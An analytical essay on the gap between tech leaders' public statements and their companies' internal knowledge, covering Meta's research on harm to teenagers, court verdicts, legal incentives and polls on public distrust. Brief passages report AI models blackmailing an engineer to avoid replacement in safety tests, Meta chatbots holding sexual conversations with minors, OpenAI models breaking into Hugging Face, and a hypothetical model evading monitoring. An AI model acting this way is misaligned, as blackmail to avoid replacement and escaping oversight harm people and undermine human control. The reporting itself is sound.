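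Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had led a user protection team at Facebook and later returned as a consultant, testified to the Senate in 2023. He had helped design a survey in which about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. He emailed his concerns to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021. Meta later said surveys like this one had led it to add features such as warnings about hurtful comments.

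The company's public reports used a different measure, prevalence, which is the share of all views that are of material that breaks its rules. In late 2021, it put the prevalence of bullying on Instagram at about 0.05%. That figure could be accurate and still mislead parents, who would probably take it to mean that hardly any teenagers come across bullying. Suppose a teenager looks at 2,000 posts a week and each has a 0.05% chance of containing bullying. The chance of seeing at least one such post that week is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

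In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that these reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users or correct Meta's misrepresentations. They were also hard to find, with no direct link from the company's home page. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that the reports measure how well Meta does against its own ability to detect problems, rather than how often users experience them.

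### Project Mercury and the virtual reality studies

In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happens when people stop using Facebook, in a project called Project Mercury. According to internal documents from a lawsuit by US school districts, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

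According to the school districts' filing, Meta called off further work and told staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the results. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* reported that a researcher wrote privately that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another employee compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's conduct. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

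Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by Legal Reader, said a pilot was meant to overcome expectation effects but failed. Those effects are a real problem, because people who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and nobody can give up Facebook without noticing. But a failed pilot is also a reason to design a better study, and the same objection applies when teenagers tell a survey that Instagram helps them. Meta relied on answers of that kind in 2021.

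A better study followed, with Meta's cooperation. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) reported on about 35,000 adults who agreed to stop using one of the two services before the 2020 US election. Those who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who stayed off for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04.

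These effects are small, and expectations may account for some of them, but they still suggest that Project Mercury had found something worth pursuing. Meta deserves credit for letting outside academics publish an unflattering result, which counts against the claim that it suppresses every finding it dislikes.

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted research on children who used its virtual reality headsets. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Sattizahn said managers then ordered the recording and notes to be deleted.

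Meta said the accusers had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, since the start of 2022. That number doesn't contradict the accusation, because the researchers complained about what the lawyers kept out of such studies.

### The 2026 trials

The internal documents went before juries in 2026. Judge Biedscheid's findings cite several of them:

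- Witnesses described a report from 2018 that called features such as autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like".
- An assessment from June 2019 found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who try to win a child's trust in order to abuse them) belonged to teenagers.
- A presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time spent on the app.
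- A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

The judge concluded that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. He also found that the platforms provide a valuable service and that other companies share the responsibility. Criminals who commit sextortion, threatening to expose a victim's intimate images, mostly use Snapchat, and far more American teenagers use YouTube every day than Instagram.

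| Case | Outcome | Amount | Position of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury found in March that Meta misled users; judge found a public nuisance in August | $942 million in total | Meta said it would appeal |
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March | $6 million, 70% of it from Meta | Meta appealed; Google said it would |
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | Settlement in August | Up to $17.1 billion | Meta denied the allegations |
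| New Mexico, privacy | Jury found in September that Meta deceived Facebook users | $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |

The verdicts are stronger evidence than accusations, because Meta's lawyers could challenge the evidence and present their own. Newsday (2026) reported that the first New Mexico jury found Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) described a narrower case in Los Angeles, where jurors blamed the companies for one woman's depression and anxiety. That verdict alone doesn't establish that executives lied, because negligence means carelessness. Higher courts could still overturn any of these judgments.

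### What the settlement settles

The settlement with the states ended a trial in Oakland, California, in its second week. The states had already questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close Instagram. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* that they accused him of promoting the feature in public although very few teenagers used it. Jurors were also expecting to hear from Zuckerberg, but the settlement meant he did not have to compare his public statements with internal documents under oath in that court.

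The settlement doesn't appear to include an admission of wrongdoing. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists none among the terms, and Meta has denied the states' allegations. The settlement therefore can't establish what the executives knew. Even an innocent company might pay to avoid 51 separate disputes, though it would presumably try to settle for less. *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (Maryland Attorney General's Office, 2026) ranks the settlement among the largest state consumer protection settlements, excluding those with tobacco companies in the 1990s.

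Meta can afford the $17.1 billion, which is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year when spread over ten years. The changes to its products may matter more. Users under 18 will by default be limited to two hours a day and blocked between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. An independent auditor will check compliance and can report concerns directly to the attorneys general.

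Some terms depend on Meta's competitors. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. According to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta said the states will receive 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt comparable protections and pay the same amount between them.

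This arrangement fits the constraint view, since a company that fears losing teenagers to TikTok would accept strict limits more readily if TikTok had them too. But Meta agreed to it only during a jury trial. Since 2023, it had been asking for a law requiring app stores to get parents' consent, which would put much of the work on Apple and Google.

### Rules for chatbots that talk to children

The first gap also appears in a newer product, Meta's chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what the chatbots could say. The document allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The company's chief ethicist and staff from its legal, public policy and engineering departments had approved it.

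Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the document was the policy that the people training the chatbots had to follow. Several departments had also reviewed it, which makes a junior employee's mistake a less likely explanation.

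In April that year, The Wall Street Journal had reported that testers posing as minors could draw Meta's chatbots into sexual conversations. Meta dismissed the tests as manufactured but also changed its products. New Mexico's judge later heard expert evidence about sexualised conversations with the chatbots. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* reports that his order requires safeguards for the chatbots.

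The episode also suggests that an ethics specialist's approval does not guarantee a sound decision. The chief ethicist took part in this one, so nobody can blame the failure on executives ignoring or never consulting a safety team.

### Research that becomes evidence in court

Lawsuits give companies a reason not to study harm. In American litigation, plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, a process called discovery. A study that finds harm helps them prove that the company knew about it, and a court can then treat the harm as deliberate misconduct rather than an accident and award much higher damages.

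Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new feature has a 40% chance of being harmful. If the company leaves a harmful feature in place, lawsuits will cost it $15 million, or $100 million if a document shows that the company knew about the harm. A study costs $1 million, and removing a harmful feature costs $20 million in lost revenue but prevents the lawsuits.

Without a study, the company's expected loss is 0.4 × $15 million, or $6 million. If a study found harm, the company would remove the feature, because removing it would cost $20 million and keeping it would cost $100 million. Its expected loss with a study is therefore $1 million for the study plus 0.4 × $20 million, or $9 million. A company that cares only about money will not run the study.

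In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of a Washington, D.C., court ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, to withhold certain documents. She found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted any research. The federal judge in the Oakland case also raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege before she approved the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

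Discovery also distorts comparisons between companies. Meta looks worse than some of its competitors partly because it employed researchers who recorded what they found. A company that never surveyed teenagers about sexual advances has no damaging results to hand over, but that doesn't show its service is safer.

### Investors and share offerings

Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, but it narrows the gap between leaders' public statements and private work mainly in documents written by lawyers. A company selling shares must describe the important risks in its prospectus, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. An alarming paragraph in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that executives are worried, since a company with indifferent executives would include it too.

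Companies can also mislead by warning that something might happen when it already has. In July 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission complaint about the company's handling of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. The commission said that for more than two years Facebook's filings had presented misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk, although the company knew that a developer had already misused it. Facebook neither admitted nor denied this.

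The $25 billion penalty in New Mexico arose from the same scandal. Schuettler (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that Judge Francis Mathew found Facebook had promised users control of their data and that "this was false". He called the deception intentional. Meta's chief legal officer described the case as an attempt to tax speech.

The rules are even stricter while a company prepares to sell shares to the public, because regulators may treat an enthusiastic interview as an illegal advertisement for the offering. Google's founders gave such an interview to *Playboy* before the company went public in 2004, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus. Executives in this position have good reason to avoid unscripted comments about their products, whether flattering or alarming.

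These rules explain caution, but they can't justify false reassurance. A chief executive who may not discuss a danger can decline to comment.

### Competitors and customers

A company that reports a fault in its product can seem worse than competitors that never looked for one. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed the results of a fictional test in which its Claude Opus 4 model was given information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 84% of runs, and news reports about AI blackmail concentrated on Claude.

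A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported results from a similar test of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. The problem was common to the industry, so a customer who had read only the first reports might have switched to a competitor whose model was no better.

If one company publishes such tests and the others don't, the honest company may lose customers, so each has a reason to wait for the others to go first. Competition also affects the third gap, because a company that invents a cheap safeguard may want to keep it secret for commercial advantage. If it does, the safeguard will protect only that company's users.

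Commercial pressure is a better excuse for withholding technical details than for misleading customers about risk. A car maker can keep its engine designs secret and still tell drivers that the brakes are faulty.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay new models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the companies as a cartel. A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

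Public statements can be risky too, because plaintiffs may use them as evidence of a private agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

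The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed. Executives who independently say similar things may not have made one, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But defending the suit is expensive even for a company that wins, so a cautious lawyer would advise a chief executive to say less about what competitors ought to do.

Antitrust law is a reasonable explanation for the absence of a joint slowdown. It doesn't explain why a company hides its own test results or rushes a launch, since the law leaves each company free to delay a product by itself. It also allows an executive to ask Congress to impose a delay on everyone.

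Governments have good reasons to be careful with antitrust exemptions. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the main car makers of using a joint research programme as cover for a conspiracy to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about AI in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for example, that companies may share information about dangerous behaviour in their models but may not discuss prices or release dates.

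### Pressure from the government

A government's power to block a company's products can discourage the company from speaking publicly. In June 2026, a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which officials would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched a new model for general use, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July.

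Lawfare's analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. By early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The order alone does not prove retaliation, and without that information outsiders find it hard to tell whether officials withdrew the models because of a specific danger or used the danger as a pretext to punish a company they had already quarrelled with over military contracts.

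Either way, the episode gives other companies a reason to say less publicly. An executive who describes a model's hacking skills in detail may give officials grounds to restrict it, and one who criticises the officials may fear that they will restrict it on other grounds. Because there are no published criteria, a company can't know which statements might lead to a restriction.

Amodei's conduct shows that leaders under such pressure may soften their language to protect the business but still hold firm on decisions they consider important. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Within days, Amodei published a statement emphasising how much the company and the administration agreed on. Four months later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, even though this hurt the company considerably.

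### Wishful thinking

Some leaders who mislead the public may have misled themselves first. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of people read the same evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each guessed what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants', even though both sides earned money for guessing correctly.

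When participants learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to reach a settlement, compared with 6% when they read the evidence first. People seem to interpret facts in their own favour as they take them in, so telling them afterwards to be objective may come too late.

Executives know their role before they read any internal study, and they have much more at stake than these volunteers. When a study finds that their product makes people unhappy, they will easily find a flaw in it, because nearly every study has one. This may have happened with Project Mercury, where the managers who blamed media coverage for the result could have believed their own explanation.

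The test for wishful thinking is whether leaders question good news as strictly as bad news. Meta's use of favourable survey answers suggests that its leaders did not. Self-deception is a poor explanation for a claim that the speaker could easily have checked. If the states were right about "Take a Break", Mosseri could have seen from Instagram's usage figures how few teenagers had turned it on.

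Wishful thinking also helps explain the second gap. A founder who is sure his company is the careful one can sincerely warn about AI without changing his launch schedule.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Tobacco companies are the classic example of businesses publicly denying what they privately knew. In 1963, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions of documents, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the main companies had deceived the public for decades.

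The evidence against the oil company Exxon is unusually precise because its scientists made numerical forecasts. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

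Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. Exxon's own projections averaged 72%, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists therefore understood the problem at least as well as the government's did.

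*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared what the company told different audiences. About 80% of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged that people were causing climate change, as did 83% of its scientists' peer-reviewed papers. Only 12% of its newspaper advertisements on the subject did so, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies hiding what it knew and has accused the researchers of selecting statements unfairly.

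Exxon's scientists published much of their work, but the company told newspaper readers something different from what it told specialists. An AI company could likewise disclose a fault deep in a technical report and leave it out of its advertisements. It is therefore useful to compare what a company tells experts with what it tells customers.

As in these cases, Meta's staff found evidence of harm that its public statements left out. But the harm is less certain. Smoking kills a large share of long-term smokers, whereas the measured effects of quitting Facebook are small on average. Researchers still argue about how much social media contributes to teenagers' distress. A small average effect can conceal severe harm to a minority, and the lawsuits are mostly about such harm. Social media also has benefits that cigarettes lack, such as helping isolated people find friends.

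The comparison with tobacco and oil companies mostly fails for catastrophic risks from AI. Tobacco and oil executives played down the dangers of their products, while several heads of frontier AI companies have publicly described their technology as a possible threat to human survival. Nobody can check an internal forecast of an AI catastrophe against thirty years of measurements, as they can with an oil company's old climate forecasts. The comparison would fit if a company's private tests showed a model escaping its controls while its executives assured customers that it was safe.

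### Disclosure, protected research and access to data

A duty to disclose works best when it specifies what companies must measure. Meta could publish accurate prevalence figures for years without telling parents what share of 13-year-olds received sexual advances. A law could require each large platform to ask a random sample of young users the same questions every year and publish the answers. Companies that had never asked would have to start, and those that already did would no longer look worse than companies that didn't.

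The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, submit to independent audits and publish reports on both. The companies write the assessments themselves, however, so they can still choose the most flattering measure.

Protecting internal research from lawsuits could discourage a company from fixing harms it finds, as the invented example shows. If plaintiffs could not use the study, the company would lose $15 million by keeping a harmful feature and $20 million by removing it, so it would keep it. A $5 million fine for not doing the study would work better. Skipping the study would then cost the company $11 million on average, compared with $9 million if it did the study and plaintiffs could still use it. The company would therefore do the study and remove the feature if it was harmful.

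Combining the fine with full protection would be worse than the fine alone, because the company would do the study, find the harm and do nothing. A sensible compromise would protect research only if the company publishes it promptly or fixes the problem.

Aviation has successfully used limited protection for people who report their own mistakes for decades. American pilots can report in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. Regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar programme for AI could let engineers report that a model had evaded its monitoring, without excusing a company that then released the model.

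Outside access to data reduces the need to trust either the company or its critics. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request internal data from large platforms to study serious risks, under rules that took effect in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers who study AI models need a similar right, because companies can close the accounts of people who test a model's safeguards without permission.

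Giving researchers access to platform data also carries risks. Cambridge Analytica obtained its data from an academic who had collected it through a personality quiz on Facebook, and platform companies have since cited users' privacy as a reason to deny researchers access. Regulators can address much of that concern by vetting applicants and letting approved researchers analyse the data on a secure system without taking copies away.

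## How much the public distrusts tech leaders, and why

Two-thirds of American adults have little or no confidence that the leaders of technology companies will act in the public's interest. In Pew's November 2026 survey, 4% had a great deal of confidence in them, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none, according to FingerLakes1.com's *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026). By comparison, 75% had confidence in the military, 71% in the police, 56% in religious leaders, 52% in journalists and 38% in business leaders. Ludwig wrote that tech leaders' combined 33% was lower than the figures for other groups, but elected officials were at 32% in the detailed results, effectively tied with tech leaders for last place.

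Pew asked a randomly chosen half of its sample about tech leaders and the other half about business leaders. The margin of error on the tech question was 2.6 points. If the margin on the business question was about the same, the margin on the difference is √(2.6² + 2.6²), or about 3.7 points. The five-point gap is therefore probably real, but Americans trust tech leaders only slightly less than they trust business leaders in general.

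In May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult gave 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies and asked which they agreed with. Unlike Pew's question, the list mentioned AI's harms. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) records that only 13% agreed that the companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". Just 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while more than twice as many (28%) agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. However, at least 60% of respondents picked neither statement about the leaders.

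### Young adults' views of nine executives

In August 2026, CNBC and the research company Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 which of nine tech leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI. At least 65% distrusted each leader, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026).

| Leader | Company | Share who trust him on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
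| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* put distrust of Altman at about 75%, but *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) and TechSpot both put it at 69%.

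Amodei has warned about AI more insistently than anyone else in the table, yet fewer young people trust him than trust Altman, Musk or even Zuckerberg, who thinks most of the common fears are overblown. This counts against the idea that candour about risk wins public trust. But the poll can't show how young people would rate Amodei if he had kept quiet, and many may never have heard his warnings.

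### Opinions about strangers

For the six leaders whose exact trust and distrust figures appear in news reports, the two figures add up to 100%. Respondents apparently had no way to say that they didn't know, or the pollsters left those answers out. This matters because many Americans could not identify some of these men. YouGov found that 46% had heard of Altman. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that 47% of registered voters had heard of Amodei's company, Anthropic, in March 2026, compared with 74% for OpenAI and 96% for both Google and Amazon. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a made-up company, so few people were ticking names at random.

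A poll that forces everyone to answer can understate how much a leader is trusted by people who know who he is. Suppose 30 of 100 respondents know who a chief executive is, and half of them trust him. The other 70 have to answer too, and 60 of them choose "don't trust" because he runs a large company, while 10 choose "trust". The poll would show that 25% of respondents trust him, compared with 50% of those who know who he is.

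Morning Consult asks people how much they trust each company or product to do the right thing. It does let them say they have no opinion, and it gets a very different result.

| Company or product | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
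| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Among people with an opinion, Anthropic does better than OpenAI and Meta AI, although its chief executive, Amodei, did worse than theirs in the CNBC poll. That poll covers young adults while the other covers all ages, and people may like a product but dislike its company's chief executive. Even so, Amodei's 24% probably reflects how young Americans regard an unfamiliar tech executive more than how they judge his record. The *Axios Harris Poll 100* (2026) also ranked Anthropic 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible American brands in May 2026.

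Gary Marcus, a scientist who criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI, polled his followers on X. He wrote in *Dario takes it on the chin* that early voters preferred Amodei to Altman by two to one, though most trusted neither. Marcus admits the poll was nowhere near scientific, but his followers presumably know who both men are, which makes it a useful contrast with CNBC's poll.

Small changes in wording can also change results substantially. In Research!America's *How much confidence do you have in each of the following*, about 50% of people said they had at least a fair amount of confidence in business leaders to act in "your best interest". Pew asked about the public's interest and got 38%. YouGov asks about AI leaders' trustworthiness "in general", whereas CNBC asked only about their conduct on AI. No single percentage can therefore be treated as the level of distrust, but across the polls,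 few people confidently support these leaders.

### More use, less trust

In a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose for two years and then slipped in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts it at 27%, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the figures for 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, however, the share fell from 30% to 20% in a single year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

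Morning Consult's tracking shows a similar rise and fall. Average net trust in ten AI brands (the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it) rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to a peak of 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Unease about AI has been growing for longer. Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust* cites Pew's finding that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

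Meanwhile, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Laughlin. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use was growing while opinion soured. People can use a product without trusting its maker. A student, for example, can rely on a chatbot for homework and still expect the company behind it to misuse her data. Americans' net trust in themselves to use AI responsibly is +16 points, compared with −14 for AI companies.

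Frequent users seem to think better of the industry. Just Capital (2026) found that 29% of daily users would have the industry monitor AI safety, compared with 18% of all adults. People who already trusted the companies were probably more willing to become daily users, so this doesn't prove that use creates trust. If more reluctant people have since started using AI, perhaps because an employer expects it, use can spread without raising the public's overall trust.

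### Other countries

Opinions of the same companies and executives differ from country to country. In Laughlin's figures, ChatGPT's net trust was 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India, compared with 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia and rose in almost every other country Morning Consult tracked.

Laughlin concludes that distrust is almost entirely a problem of the English-speaking rich countries. His figures show that the recent decline in trust fits this pattern, but low trust is not confined to those countries, because people in Sweden, the Netherlands and Russia all trust ChatGPT less than Americans do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that, across 30 countries, the share of people who trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data fell only from 50% in 2023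 to 48% in 2025.

The gap of more than 60 points between Nigeria and the United States would be hard to explain if the executives' characters were the main cause of distrust. Differences between the countries must matter too, such as what people expect AI to do to their jobs or how they regard powerful institutions in general. The comparison is imperfect, because trusting ChatGPT is not the same as trusting Altman, and people outside the United States may know less about the executives' conduct.

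### Testing the causes

Polls can show that people who distrust tech leaders also worry about their jobs, but not whether the distrust or the worry came first. Comparing leaders, age groups, countries and dates can still make some explanations for the distrust less plausible. Fear for jobs and experience of social media are the best-supported explanations, and warnings about extinction are the least supported.

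General distrust of powerful people explains much of the public's distrust of tech leaders. Americans already had little confidence in business leaders and elected officials, and eight in ten think businesses have raised prices more than necessary, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026). Young people are pessimistic about the economy as well as technology. In the CNBC poll, 50% expected the economy to get worse and 22% expected it to improve. But Americans are not losing confidence in every group. Confidence in journalists was 43% in December 2025, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Pew: Majority of Americans have low confidence in journalists* (2026), and 52% eleven months later.

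The distrust is older than the AI boom, so people's experience of social media is a plausible cause. In late 2018, four years before ChatGPT, 55% of Americans told Pew Research Center that tech leaders rarely or never admitted mistakes and took responsibility for them. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that about seven in ten now think social media companies have too much power in politics. Morning Consult found that Americans trust social media platforms to use AI responsibly even less than they trust AI companies to do so (net trust of −23 versus −14).

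The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) counted Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states among the causes of a growing "techlash". This is a journalist's interpretation, and the timing limits how much the settlement could explain. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reported that two-thirds of Americans already had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg in February 2025, before the settlement. The conduct behind the lawsuits could have damaged his reputation long before Meta settled them.

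Worry about data is common but seems fairly steady. A third of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI companies collect and misuse personal data, and almost as many agreed that the companies train AI on it without clear consent. Of the 11 areas of life in the survey, people had the worst expectations of AI for privacy. These worries may help explain why trust is low, but not why it fell in 2026, unless they grew at about the same time.

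Fear of job losses fits the timing of the changes in trust better. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs dipped to 73% in 2025, when trust in businesses was highest, and rose to 79% in 2026, when trust fell. Among adults under 30, the share rose 13 points in the same year that trust fell ten points. The pattern roughly holds across countries. Most Nigerians, Indians and South Koreans expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expect it to eliminate more than it creates.

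Some cases don't fit this pattern, though. Most Japanese people also expect AI to create jobs, yet they trust ChatGPT little more than Americans do. The share of adults aged 45 to 59 who expect job losses rose nine points in 2026, but Gallup describes the fall in trust as especially a problem among the young. Young adults may have further reasons for their distrust. Park (2026) reports in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that they are driving a rise in concern about AI's effects on education and the environment.

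The evidence on whether leaders' wealth and politics cause distrust is mostly indirect. People in households earning over $100,000 trust AI companies to use AI responsibly by a net 11 points, while those in households earning under $50,000 distrust them by a net 22. The poorer group may resent billionaires, fear for their jobs or have had worse experiences with technology. A poll for Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, found that 42% thought tech leaders' meetings with policymakers gave companies undue influence, while 35% saw them as a chance for officials to hear the industry's concerns.

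Politics seems to have divided opinion more than lowered it. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation was one point better among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points better in 2026, after a change of president. Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. But Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell most among Republicans in 2026, from 41% to 35%, a drop that is unlikely to be explained by disapproval of the executives' ties to President Trump.

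### Warnings and safety incidents

Some people in the industry blame public opposition to AI on warnings from its own leaders. Zhitong Finance's *Anthropic CEO Rejects "Pessimistic Remarks Trigger AI Backlash"* (2026) reported that an investor had argued that Amodei's warnings fuelled opposition to AI, and especially to data centres. The polls give little support to the idea that warnings of catastrophe are responsible. Only 20% of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI companies' products might end human civilisation, about half as many as chose misinformation (39%) or threats to jobs (38%).

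The public more often complains that companies warn too little. A third agreed that companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns, and only 13% agreed that they are upfront about their products' limitations and risks. Forecasts of job losses are a more likely cause of resentment, because so many people already fear losing work. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) recalls that Amodei predicted huge losses of white-collar jobs but has more recently described AI as multiplying what people produce. Altman also softened his message as both men's companies prepared to sell shares to the public. People who noticed could reasonably wonder whether the forecasts had changed because of the evidence or to appeal to investors.

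Safety incidents don't explain the distrust well. Trust in AI brands was already falling in late 2025, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. When the CNBC results came out weeks after that breach, Altman, OpenAI's CEO, was still the second most trusted of the nine leaders. The breach may have lowered everyone's rating at once, but young people don't seem to have held it against Altman in particular. Laughlin links the decline in trust to news about deepfakes, chatbots' effects on mental health, and layoffs that companies attributed to AI. The dates match, but he doesn't test whether people who saw that news lost more trust than people who didn't.

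### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

On 15 August 2026, two days after CNBC published its poll, Amodei gave his own explanation in a post on X. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry, and always suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In his view, the causes go back decades and AI is only the latest case.

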